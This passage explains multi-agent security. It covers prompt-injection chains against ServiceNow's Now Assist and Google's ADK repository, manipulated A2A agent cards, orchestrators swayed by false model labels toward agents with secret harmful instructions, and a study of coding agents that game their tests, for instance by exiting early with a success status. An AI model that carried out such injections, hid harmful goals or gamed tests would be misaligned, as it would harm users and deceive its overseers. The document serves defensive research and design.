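Researchers built most of the systems in those experiments to attack them, but ServiceNow and Google built theirs for ordinary work. In each, a security company found that an agent reading strangers' text could trigger a more privileged agent. Both systems checked someone's permissions before the more privileged agent acted, but not those of the person who wrote the text.

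### How ServiceNow's agents find one another

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, comes with ready-made agents for jobs such as sorting support tickets. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack on these agents by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research.

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a feature called agent discovery looks for another that can. This feature relies on two background components. The AiA ReAct Engine acts as an orchestrator, passing information between agents and delegating tasks to them. The component ServiceNow calls the "Orchestrator" is closer to a router, since it searches for the most suitable agent. Costello found that most users, and even administrators,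 don't know that either component exists.

The search finds an agent only if the underlying model supports discovery, the agent is marked as discoverable, and it belongs to the team attached to the chat channel where the conversation began. At the time, all three conditions were met by default. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported discovery. Publishing an agent made it discoverable, and deploying several agents to one channel put them in the same team.

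An administrator who added a ticket summariser and a record editor to the same chat panel therefore allowed one to call the other, perhaps without realising it. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, by contrast, developers declare each permitted handoff in advance.

### One ticket copied into another

For his main example, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an admin could use. One reads and summarises support tickets. The other, a record-management agent, can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets.

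He also set up a user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he created a ticket and wrote instructions in its description field for any agent that might read it. He wrote that the agent had to copy another ticket's description into this one to finish its original job, and suggested that it look for other agents if it couldn't do this itself. ServiceNow's access control lists prevented the user from reading that other ticket.

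The instructions had no effect until the admin ran the summarising agent on the attacker's ticket. That agent treated the instructions as part of its task and recruited the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text into the ticket. The attacker owned the ticket, so he could read the text.

The attacker used their own permissions only to create the ticket and to read it afterwards. The steps in between used the admin's permissions, because Now Assist agents by default run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, and the admin had started this one. The platform therefore checked only whether the admin could read the confidential ticket.

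Running an agent with the invoking user's permissions is often a good precaution, and it would protect the shop from its dishonest customer. At ServiceNow it helped the attacker, because the victim invoked the agent and had far more access than the attacker did. An attacker could therefore do more with a hostile ticket if the person who read it had more access.

Both agents in this example had the admin's permissions, so the difference between them was in their tools. The admin was allowed to edit tickets, but the summarising agent's job was only to read them. Agent discovery found another agent that could edit them.

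ServiceNow already had a record of the ticket's owner, which could have exposed the attack. The owner's identity determined who could open the ticket but did not affect what an agent could do after reading it.

In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent assign roles, including admin, to the malicious user. An attacker with the admin role would no longer need the agents. Where the installation could send email, he also used it to email the contents of records outside the organisation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works.

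### ServiceNow's answer and later changes

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. ServiceNow's position was reasonable in that customers could change every setting involved, but they had to know that agents could recruit one another before they could decide to stop it.

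AppOmni's main advice was to use supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email, so that the user has to confirm each action before it happens. An admin who had asked for a summary would see a request to edit a ticket and could refuse it. According to AppOmni, switching on one system property cancels this protection for any agent with at least one autonomous tool, because all of that agent's tools then run autonomously. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists the property as off by default, so most customers only need to leave it off.

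AppOmni also advised customers to split their agents into small teams, each containing only the agents needed for one job. The summarising agent then could not have found the record-management agent. AppOmni acknowledges that a hostile ticket could still redirect the agents within a team. Finally, it recommended monitoring agents for departures from their original task, and it sells a product that does this.

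In December 2025 ServiceNow added a control called role masking. A role is a bundle of permissions, and a mask is a list of the roles that an agent may use. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, administrators have to configure a mask for agents that run with the invoking user's permissions. They can apply further masks to the workflow that contains the agent and to the tools it calls. If $P(v)$ stands for the roles of $v$, the user who invoked the workflow, and $M_w$, $M_a$ and $M_t$ are the lists for the workflow, agent and tool, the tool runs with

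$$P(v)\cap M_w\cap M_a\cap M_t.$$

ServiceNow also checks at each stage whether the remaining roles allow access to the next component.

Under this rule, a mask can never give an agent a role that the invoking user lacks. An administrator can get around this limit by running the agent as an "AI user", a dedicated account with its own fixed roles, like the service account of the shop's refunds agent. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, confirms that masks do not apply to an agent that runs this way and that the option can give it elevated access.

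Masks should limit the worst damage in Costello's tests. If the record-management agent's list includes the roles for reading and editing tickets but not the role for managing users, a hostile ticket could no longer make that agent turn an ordinary user into an admin. Preventing the copied ticket would be harder, because the attack needed roles that must be on the list for the agent to do its job of reading and editing tickets.

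The formula does not include the permissions of the ticket's author. IPC Inspection, the Android defence, used a similar intersection, but with the permissions of the app that sent the message. ServiceNow uses the permissions of the user who started the conversation, who was the admin in Costello's attack.

A role mask on the summarising agent probably would not affect the record-management agent it recruited, because ServiceNow describes masks as passing from workflow to agent to tool. If it did, a read-only mask would have prevented the copy. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Costello's attack with role masking in use.

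Some of the new protection still depends on settings. Role masking is on by default, but ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* gives "false" as the fallback value and tells administrators to make sure the property exists. Without masking, agents inherit all of the invoking user's roles. ServiceNow also made new installations deny access to agents unless a rule explicitly allows it, but customers who upgrade an existing installation have to opt in. Denying access by default would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the admin was allowed to use both agents.

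### A gate for maintainers in Google's repository

Google's Agent Development Kit, which Trail of Bits had used to build its vulnerable systems, has a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can report a problem there by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, described two ways for an outsider to start agents that Google had reserved for maintainers.

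On the public side, a triage agent ran when someone opened a pull request. It had only three tools, which let it read the pull request, add a label and post a comment.

The private side had two workflows built on Google's Gemini model. In one, an agent followed whatever instructions a maintainer wrote in a comment, and in the other it reviewed a pull request. A dispatcher, which was a router with fixed rules, started a workflow only if a comment began by mentioning the Gemini tool and came from an account with a trusted status, such as member or collaborator.

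A stranger could not get past this gate with clever wording, because the dispatcher checked only the account that posted the comment. But the triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status. Google had given the agent a personal access token for this account, a long-lived credential that lets a program act as a user. The dispatcher therefore treated the agent's comments as those of a trusted collaborator. In effect, the agent could start any workflow that a collaborator could start by commenting, although its list of three tools did not show this ability.

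Lisichkin tested the idea in a copy of the set-up, using one of his own accounts as adk-bot. At first the model did not follow his instructions, because its developers had told it to follow the project's guidelines for contributors. He then wrote a pull request that met those guidelines and presented the request to call Gemini as a normal step in triage. The triage agent posted the comment, the dispatcher accepted it, and the Gemini agent began work on an outsider's instructions.

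There was good evidence that the same thing could happen in Google's own repository. Another researcher had already made the real triage agent post a marker the researcher had chosen, and anyone could see adk-bot's status and the dispatcher's rules. Lisichkin does not report running the full chain there.

The Gemini agent was supposed to use only a limited set of GitHub functions. But Google had not restricted its other built-in tools, so it could also run commands and read the temporary token that GitHub issued for the job. This token allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to the code. Lisichkin considered it fairly weak until he learned that its holder could also edit other people's comments. Through a different GitHub interface, the holder could submit and dismiss reviews as well.

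He then worked out how someone could use these powers to get malicious code accepted. The attacker first builds a reputation with honest contributions, then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with harmful code, and waits until a collaborator asks for a review. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the hostile instructions, which make the agent rewrite the collaborator's comment on the harmful pull request so that it seems to ask for an automated check. The agent posts a favourable review, removes the request for a human review and changes the labels. Lisichkin demonstrated the forged record with his own accounts, but a maintainer would still have had to believe it and merge the code.

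### From an issue report to the repair agent

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more workflows to the repository. One ran an analysis agent whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and the agent commented on some of them. The other ran a repair agent that could write code to fix an issue and open a pull request, but only after a trusted person posted a particular command.

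The analysis agent also commented as adk-bot. An outsider could open an issue that made it post the command, which the repair workflow would accept as coming from a collaborator. The repair agent would then read the same issue, including any instructions the outsider had put in it.

This path was more dangerous than the one through the triage agent because the repair agent had access to more valuable credentials: adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. Google had tried to limit the agent to safe commands with a filter, but gaps in the filter let an attacker run other code. Lisichkin recorded a demonstration in which text in an issue led to the theft of the personal access token.

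Lisichkin could not tell whether a thief could have used Google's real token to put code directly into the main branch, the central version of the project. The repair workflow's settings included permission to change code, but those settings applied only to the temporary token that GitHub creates for each run. The repair agent instead used adk-bot's token, whose permissions outsiders could not see. Lisichkin was less cautious in his timeline, where the July 2 entry describes the token as still "broadly scoped".

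It was also unclear at first what the cloud key could access. Google later confirmed that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, but in a separate project used to manage Google's work on GitHub.

### Google's fixes and the missing reward

Pillar reported the triage path to Google on June 2, 2026 and the repair path on June 5. Google accepted the first report on June 3 and the second on June 5. By July 2, Google had removed the analysis and repair workflows. It confirmed on July 9 that it had hardened the repository in response to the first report, and on July 21 that it had fixed the problem in the second. Pillar published both on August 3.

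Google did not pay Pillar a reward for reporting the triage path, but credited it on its honourable mentions page. Google reasoned that an attacker could use the stolen token to tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code. Google does not reward reports in which an attacker has to deceive a person before compromising the software supply chain, the shared code that other developers build on.

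That is a fair assessment of the final harm, but the forged review was meant to mislead the person whose judgement Google was relying on. An outsider could also start the maintainers' agent without deceiving anyone, so the privilege boundary had failed whether or not bad code would have reached users.

Stealing the token through the repair path required no human mistake, so the same reasoning does not apply there. Google argued instead that the repair path had limited impact because an internal import and review step stood between the GitHub repository and Google's codebase. When Pillar published its account, Google had not yet decided whether to pay a reward for the repair-path report.

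On the day of Pillar's second report, the GitHub user DevVaibhav07 (2026) proposed another fix: the triage workflow and two others should check the author's status before running, as the dispatcher already did. This would have stopped strangers from starting the triage agent by opening a pull request. It would also have made the agent much less useful, since contributions from strangers most need sorting. The proposal exempted runs that someone started by hand, so hostile text could still have reached the agent that way.

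Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own narrow identity instead of a human user's account. If adk-bot had not been a collaborator, the triage agent could still have read and commented on strangers' pull requests, but the dispatcher would have ignored its comments.

### Pillar's claim to a first

Pillar calls its finding the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. *Google touché par une première* (Baba Aissa, 2026) repeated the claim a day later in the French outlet Numerama.

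Nine months before Pillar's report, Costello used one ServiceNow agent to recruit a more powerful one, with the vendor's own agents and default settings. Pillar's claim to be first therefore holds only if "production" excludes his attack on this commercial product. It arguably does, because Costello chose which agents to deploy and created the malicious user himself. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, accordingly lists his work as risk research, not an incident. Lisichkin, by contrast, found his flaws in a system that Google was running and that anyone could reach.

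But Lisichkin ran the triage attack in a copy of that system, so Numerama's phrase "real conditions" overstates the test. He probably never had Google's real token, since he had to guess what it allowed. Pillar gave Google a log of other people's attempts to inject instructions into the repository's agents, but doesn't report that any reached a privileged agent. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes what attackers could have done and mentions no actual theft.

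Pillar may well have published the first flaw of this kind in a named organisation's live system, but this is hard to confirm because a company can find and fix such a flaw without telling anyone. Neither case is evidence that criminals were already using the technique.

### Open discovery and a borrowed identity

The table traces whose authority each attack used.

| | ServiceNow | Google: triage path | Google: repair path |
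|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the hostile text | User who could only open tickets | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Who started the agent that read it | An admin | The attacker, by opening a pull request | The attacker, by opening an issue |
| Authority that agent used | The admin's | adk-bot's | adk-bot's |
| How the powerful agent was reached | A search for a capable agent | A comment from a trusted account | A comment from a trusted account |
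| Authority the powerful agent used | The admin's | A temporary token for the job | adk-bot's token and a cloud key |

ServiceNow's platform let agents find one another, so an attacker could reach the record-management agent, without naming it or giving its address, by writing a ticket that described work the summarising agent couldn't do. Smaller teams are a direct remedy because each agent can find fewer others.

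Google's agents had no such search. A diagram of which agents could call which would probably have shown no link between the triage agent and the Gemini agent. The triage agent could still trigger the Gemini agent because it could write comments on a page where the Gemini agent's dispatcher looked for commands. Dividing the agents into teams would have made no difference while they shared that page. An audit would have had to check what each agent's account could trigger, as well as which tools the agent had.

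Google's dispatcher treated collaborator status as proof that a person had decided to run the workflow. That assumption was sensible until Google gave the same status to an agent that could repeat what strangers told it. Removing the agent's collaborator status would have closed both of Google's paths. A similar fix would not have worked at ServiceNow, because the admin there was a real person who had asked for help with a ticket.

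The two cases therefore need different limits on authority. At Google, the attacker was the originating principal, because opening a pull request or an issue started the chain. If the system had passed the attacker's status along with the request, the dispatcher and the repair workflow would both have refused it. At ServiceNow, the originating principal was the admin, so the same rule would have allowed the copy. To stop it, the platform would also have had to consider who wrote the ticket.

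## False descriptions and identities that attract tasks and authority

In the ServiceNow and Google cases, the attacker had to reach a powerful agent that someone else had set up. An attacker can also offer their own agent and get a router to choose it. The agent then receives whatever comes with the task, such as a customer's address, access to files or the orchestrator's trust in its reports.

A router that compares a request $m$ with the agents' descriptions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ makes a choice that depends on all of them:

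$$a=R(m,d_1,\dots,d_n).$$

Someone who publishes an agent controls one of the descriptions, which can affect every user's requests, whereas a dishonest user controls $m$, which affects one request. If the shop looked for an outside agent to arrange courier collections of faulty products, its orchestrator would have to choose among unfamiliar agents based on their owners' descriptions.

### What an agent card contains

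The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find and call one another. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. Each agent has an agent card, a small file that describes its identity, skills and address and is stored at a fixed location on its owner's domain.

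*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an orchestrator uses these files. It downloads the candidate agents' cards and puts the parts written in ordinary language into its model's input, including each agent's name, description and list of skills with sample requests. The model picks an agent, and the orchestrator sends the task to the address on that agent's card, without requiring a person to review the card first.

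Software can check that an agent's card has the eight required fields in the right format. An optional digital signature can show that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it. The protocol doesn't check whether the agent can do what its owner claims. It also has no standard registry and no fixed meanings for skills (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so developers have to write their own routing table or let a language model match tasks to agents.

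In the month A2A was released, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) listed forged agent cards as a way to hijack tasks, steal data and impersonate agents.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the attacks by their main aim.

| Aim | Attack | What the card's author does |
|---|---|---|
| Alter selection | Indirect injection | Writes orders to the orchestrator into the card |
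| Alter selection | Ranking manipulation | Adds boasts or unsupported performance figures |
| Alter selection | Evaluator manipulation | Asks an automated safety checker for a good verdict |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Lists skills that differ from what the agent does |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless singly but dangerous together |
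| Misrepresent capabilities | Out-of-context skills | Adds unrelated skills, such as cryptocurrency transfers by a weather agent |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises words with look-alike characters |
| Evade detection | Context pollution | Buries hostile text in harmless text |
| Evade detection | URL pivot | Gives a deceptive address for the agent |
| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory |

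A deceptive address helps an attacker evade detection and also determines who receives the task. In an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The orchestrator then correctly chooses the trusted agent based on the copied card, but sends the task to the address the attacker supplied.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked whether anyone was doing such things by requesting a card from each of 36.1 million internet domains, and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled the cards independently and then resolved their few disagreements. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent. Its description included ordinary marketing claims, but also recommended the agent as the top choice whenever someone asked for tools of its kind. A filter that looks for commands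 could easily miss this recommendation because it was not phrased as a command.

Clear abuse was therefore rare, but public cards were also rare, at fewer than one per 100,000 domains. The survey provides little evidence about the private catalogues that companies may use instead. Its labels also cover only the text of the cards, and an agent with a harmless card can still misuse what it receives.

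### Checking cards before the orchestrator reads them

The same researchers built a checker called SecCard. It first rejects cards that lack required fields, then uses fixed rules to add points for warning signs such as commands, superlatives, hidden characters and skills that don't fit the description. It labels a card suspicious at 3 to 7 points and malicious at 8 or more. Separately, a language model reads the card and gives its own verdict. Because this model has no tools or memory, hostile text in the card could at worst make it return a wrong verdict.

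The researchers tested the language-model part by altering 60 benign real cards in each of the ten ways and having nine models judge the results. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught only 33.7%. Some models detected boasts less reliably than orders. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 caught every card with injected orders but only 75% of those with ranking manipulation.

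False alarms were a larger problem on the 310 cards from the survey. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that the human reviewers distrusted, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, so an orchestrator that rejected every card it flagged would exclude almost half of the benign agents.

SecCard's language model reads at most six kilobytes of a card's text. That was enough for more than 95% of the real cards, but an attacker could pad a card to push hostile text past the limit, where only the fixed rules could catch it.

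Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured how often a checker detects a manipulated card, but not how often a router picks the agent behind it. Alsheich and colleagues measured something close to this, using agent descriptions in Microsoft's AutoGen framework instead of A2A cards. They put one malicious agent, whose answers were always wrong, among four benign ones. Its description instructed the router to send it every task. The router chose it for 75.3% of questions in one benchmark and 67.3% in another. However, the router ran on a model with only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might not follow such a blatant instruction.

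### Labels that bring authority

Many orchestrators also see which model each agent runs on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false model labels change which agents receive authority. In its 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator could not change files itself and had to work through four other agents. One of them had secret instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the other three served the user.

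The researchers hid the agents' labels, showed them truthfully or swapped them. A label could give the name of the agent's model, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it belonged to the same family as the orchestrator's model. They tested eight orchestrators, two from each of the GPT-5.6, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. All eight ran in OpenCode, a harness (the software that connects an orchestrator to its agents and tools). The GLM and Minimax models also ran in OpenClaw, and the GPT and Minimax models also ran in Pi, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

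In one run, a user asked the orchestrator, GLM-5.2, to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, whose script deleted every directory named "cache". The labels showing which agents belonged to the GLM family were reversed. The only GLM agent was labelled as coming from another family, and the orchestrator let it inspect the script but not delete anything. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna was labelled as GLM, and the orchestrator gave it the cleanup. It deleted files from several system directories. A third agent checked the result only after the deletion, and the orchestrator reported success although the dangerous script was still installed.

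The label may not have determined the outcome of that run. All three real outsiders had the family label, so an orchestrator choosing at random would have picked one of them three times in four. The agent that inspected the script had also recommended the cleanup without warning about it.

The averages across the OpenCode systems are better evidence. The orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what was done rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The tier label comes closest to measuring prestige. When it was reversed, the risky agent was among the first called in 33.9% of tasks, up from 12.3%, and received permission to act in 19.2%, up from 13.9%. These figures show a shift in attention and authority, but they don't measure how much checking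 a prestigious label prevented.

Some of the shift may have causes other than the labels. Each scenario had 63 tasks, just enough to cover every combination of seven ways of labelling agents, three secret goals and three rules about how many agents to consult. Each task used only one of four line-ups of models, so the researchers could not test every combination with all four. In Mao and colleagues' paired examples, the line-up changes along with the label. In one pair, the risky agent also moves from fourth place in the list to first, which could by itself make an orchestrator more likely to call it.

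When another agent's evidence contradicted the risky agent's advice, orchestrators still adopted or acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. Such conflicts were uncommon, and the risky agent kept its authority in this way in only 760 runs. The danger still spread in 13.4% of tasks when all four agents had answered and the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it changed course later.

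How often the system made an independent check before acting depended heavily on the harness. It did so in 46.8% of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw. Forcing a check also helped less in OpenClaw, because OpenClaw passed fewer of the agents' safer answers back to the orchestrator.

Mao and colleagues tested hiding the labels as a remedy with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. This improved 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses), but the final harm score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only in OpenClaw, from 16.7 to 14.4. It rose slightly in the other two harnesses.

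### Routing on test results

Alsheich and colleagues designed a router called ANTAP that doesn't read labels or descriptions, an approach they call a "linguistic firewall". Before an agent joins the system, the operator gives it test questions (1,000 in the main experiment). The agent scores $+1$ on a question if it answers correctly without using a forbidden tool, and $-1$ otherwise. A separate program turns each question into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the question's meaning.

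For each agent $i$, the operator then finds the weights $w_i$ that best predict its scores $y_{ij}$ from the question embeddings $q_j$. When a new request with embedding $z$ arrives, the router picks the agent with the highest predicted score:

$$w_i=\arg\min_{w}\sum_j\,(y_{ij}-w\cdot q_j)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad a^*=\arg\max_i\; w_i\cdot z.$$

The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small so that they don't fit chance patterns in the test data. If a request about a courier scored 0.6 for an honest agent and $-0.2$ for the attacker's agent, the router would pick the honest one regardless of what the attacker had written on a card.

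With ANTAP, the malicious agent's share of questions fell from 75.3% to 0.2% on the first benchmark and from 67.3% to 0.4% on the second. In the standard set-up, the ANTAP router took 27 milliseconds per choice, compared with 428 milliseconds for the router that read descriptions.

The figures are low partly because the malicious agent was designed to fail every test question, so a router that relied on test results would tend to avoid it. A competent agent with a dishonest owner would do well in the tests and be given tasks because of its results. For example, the shop's customers might get their parcels collected on time while the agent's owner sold their addresses.

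A harder test used agents with a backdoor, which behave normally until a certain phrase appears. ANTAP sent them at most 2.4% of the questions containing the phrase, compared with 73% to 79% for the router that read descriptions. Half of the calibration questions had contained the phrase, so the operator had in effect already seen the misbehaviour. When the researchers removed those questions, the rate was still 4.6% or less. But the backdoored agent ran on an old model that answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, while the best honest agent answered about 71% correctly. So the results don't show that ANTAP would avoid a capable agent whose trigger phrase never came up in testing.

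The method was much weaker at finding agents that would refuse harmful requests. All the agents in this experiment were honest, but some refused more than others, and the operator had only 32 examples to learn from. ANTAP sent 54.55% of harmful requests to an agent that complied, according to the paper's table, or 64.77% according to its text. Adding words chosen to mislead the router made little difference (the rate stayed between 55% and 63%), but an attacker has little reason to manipulate a router that already fails more than half the time.

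Alsheich and colleagues assume that the operator runs the tests in a trusted environment with clean data. The operator would also need to know that the agent hasn't changed since the tests, which is hard when it runs on someone else's computers. The agent's owner could pass the tests with one model and then substitute another.

### When an agent games its tests

Test results can mislead a router even when they are reported honestly. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with rewards for passing automated tests. Some agents learned to pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the test program early with a status that meant success, or by adding a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes.

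The researchers then had an orchestrator assign each new problem to one of four coding agents, one of which gamed its tests. They showed the orchestrator each agent's earlier code, pass rate, and supposed size and cost, but identified the agents only by code name. For comparison, they replaced the gaming agent with an ordinary version of the same model and kept everything else about it the same.

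Several orchestrators chose the gaming agent more often than its ordinary counterpart, even when the researchers removed the sizes and costs and asked only for as many correct solutions as possible. The records accurately showed which submissions had passed, so no false description caused these choices. The orchestrators could also see the agents' earlier code and could have noticed the tricks.

The extra work could help the tricks spread, because some other agents copied the method when they saw the gaming agent's successful submissions as examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied it in 69% to 77% of its own submissions with one of the two gaming agents, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

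Hu and colleagues defeated all the tricks they studied with a stricter test that ran the solution in isolation and compared its answers directly with the correct ones. Having another model review the code blocked most gamed submissions, but also some genuine solutions. Most reviewer models accepted more gamed code when told that it had passed the tests. ANTAP would have a similar weakness if an agent could game the calibration questions, because the router would count the false successes as evidence of skill.

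### What a signature proves

A signature on an agent card lets a client detect tampering. The owner's software puts the card into a standard form and signs it with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the address, the check fails. According to *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, an attacker could otherwise substitute a card that redirects calls to another host, removes a login requirement or adds skills that the real agent lacks. Developers using AG2 have to turn on signing and signature checking separately.

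Anyone can create a key and sign a card with it, so, as Ghumare stresses, a client that finds a valid signature still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. If the client accepts only keys from companies it knows, an attacker can't pass off a copied card as one of theirs. But one of those companies could sign an exaggerated description of its own agent, and so could an attacker who had stolen its key. A valid signature on the cryptocurrency agent's card would have shown who recommended the agent, but the client still wouldn't have known whether the agent deserved the recommendation.

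Proof of identity can increase harm if an orchestrator takes it as proof of good conduct. When Mao and colleagues kept the model labels and added proof that they were genuine, Minimax-M3's harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, but barely changed in OpenClaw. The researchers say the proof made the labels more persuasive. It could not reveal the secret instructions that the risky agent's owner had given it, because it verified only the model's name.

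A signed card would help the shop keep out impostors and trace a courier agent that misused an address. It would not make a dishonest agent safe to use, so the shop would still need to limit what it hands over, for example with a token that covers only one customer's order.

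## Limiting an agent to the authority of whoever made the request

Most of the attacks described so far benefit the attacker because the handling agent can do something the attacker can't. A designer can remove that benefit without making the router harder to fool. If an agent working on a customer's request can use only the customer's permissions, a customer who tricks the router into picking the refunds agent gains nothing.

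Limiting an agent to the requester's authority restricts only actions that need permission. It doesn't stop someone from steering a harmful question to a model that refuses less often, because answering a question requires no permission.

### The intersection rule

Write $u$ for the originating principal, $a$ for the handling agent and $T$ for the privileges granted for this task. The agent's effective authority is

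$$E=P(u)\cap P(a)\cap T.$$

The agent may perform an operation only if all three sets contain it. $P(u)$ prevents requesters from using the agent's authority to do what they aren't permitted to do themselves, $P(a)$ limits the agent to its own job even when the requester has broader permissions, and $T$ limits it to the current task.

The table applies the rule to the shop's refunds agent, assuming that this agent can also read orders to check a claim.

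| | Customer asks for $480 on order 1182 | Manager asks for a $40 refund on order 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Requester may | Read order 1182 | Read any order; refund any order up to $500 |
| Refunds agent may | Read any order; refund any order up to $500 | Read any order; refund any order up to $500 |
| Task grant | Read order 1182; refund it up to $480 | Read order 1182; refund it up to $40 |
| Effective authority | Read order 1182 | Read order 1182; refund it up to $40 |

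The customer's refund still fails, even though the message has fooled both the router and whatever wrote the task grant. In the manager's case, hostile text might persuade the agent to try to pay $480 on some other order, but the payment service would refuse because the task grant doesn't cover that payment.

Requests often pass through several agents, so the limit has to survive each handover. Gallo gives every step $i$ an authority context $C_i$, the set of privileges that the step carries. The originating principal selects the first one from their own privileges, so $C_0\subseteq P(u)$, and every later step must satisfy

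$$C_{i+1}\subseteq C_i.$$

This condition is called attenuation. Authority can narrow at each step but never widen, so no later step can add a privilege that was missing at the start or dropped along the way. The customer's request starts with permission only to read order 1182, and it can't gain any other permission, whether it goes straight to the refunds agent or passes through an orchestrator and the orders agent first.

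$C_i$ is the authority that came with the request, which may differ from the permissions of the agent at that step. Under the intersection rule, an agent's own permissions matter only when that agent performs an operation, so a manager can send a refund request through the general agent, which can't issue refunds, and the refunds agent can still act on it. Android's IPC Inspection would have removed the refund permission at the general agent, because it reduced each app's permissions to those it shared with its caller.

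Services may also use different names for the same permission. A shop may call a payment a refund while its bank calls it an outgoing transfer, so someone has to write a translation between the two. Gallo treats the translation as given. If the translation allows too much, the system will consistently enforce a limit that is too loose.

### Exchanging tokens at each step

A service can apply the rule only if it knows who made the request. In OAuth, the usual way to pass this on is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in an internet standard known as RFC 8693. If a manager asks for a refund, the exchange could go like this:

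1. The refunds agent receives the manager's token along with the task.
2. It sends that token to the authorisation server as the subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the agent itself.
3. It names the service it wants to call and the scope, or range of access, that it needs there.
4. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token for the payment service.

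Under what the standard calls impersonation, the new token identifies only the manager, so the payment service can't detect that an agent is involved. Under delegation, the token identifies both the manager and the agent, so the payment service can check the refund against both sets of permissions.

The standard permits the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, and leaves the trust model and the tokens' security properties to whoever deploys the system. Attenuation therefore holds only if the server's policy forbids issuing a token with more authority than the subject token. The server should also check who is asking, or anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

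A delegation token's "act" claim names the current actor, and the server can nest earlier actors inside that claim. But services must not use the earlier names to decide on access. The standard describes them as "informational only", in a passage quoted by *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note of February 2026. This restriction doesn't affect the intersection rule, which needs only the requester, the current agent and the task. A shop that wanted to refuse any refund request that had passed through an outside agent would need more than the standard provides.

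The note, written with help from two AI models, argues that the history is also easy to fake. The server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same chain. A compromised agent could combine a token from Alice's task with the credential of an agent that had only worked for Bob, and the server would sign a record of a delegation that never happened.

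The note describes no test on a real server. The false token would still name Alice as the person behind the request, so a service that applied the intersection rule would allow nothing beyond Alice's permissions. But the attacker could choose which agent's permissions were combined with hers, and the action would be logged under an agent that had no part in her task. The standard already has a partial defence, an optional claim listing who may act on a token.

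### Drafts for agents that act for users

Several authors have proposed ways to fill these gaps, but so far only in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire unless renewed. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve the list of earlier actors, which differ partly in how much of the list they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the more basic problem that existing specifications don't record delegation consistently across token types.

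*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) is closest to what developers can already use. It combines user consent, tokens that only one holder can use at a particular resource, and token exchange that narrows permissions, and it adds no new token claims. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) also combines existing extensions, including some for identities that cross organisations.

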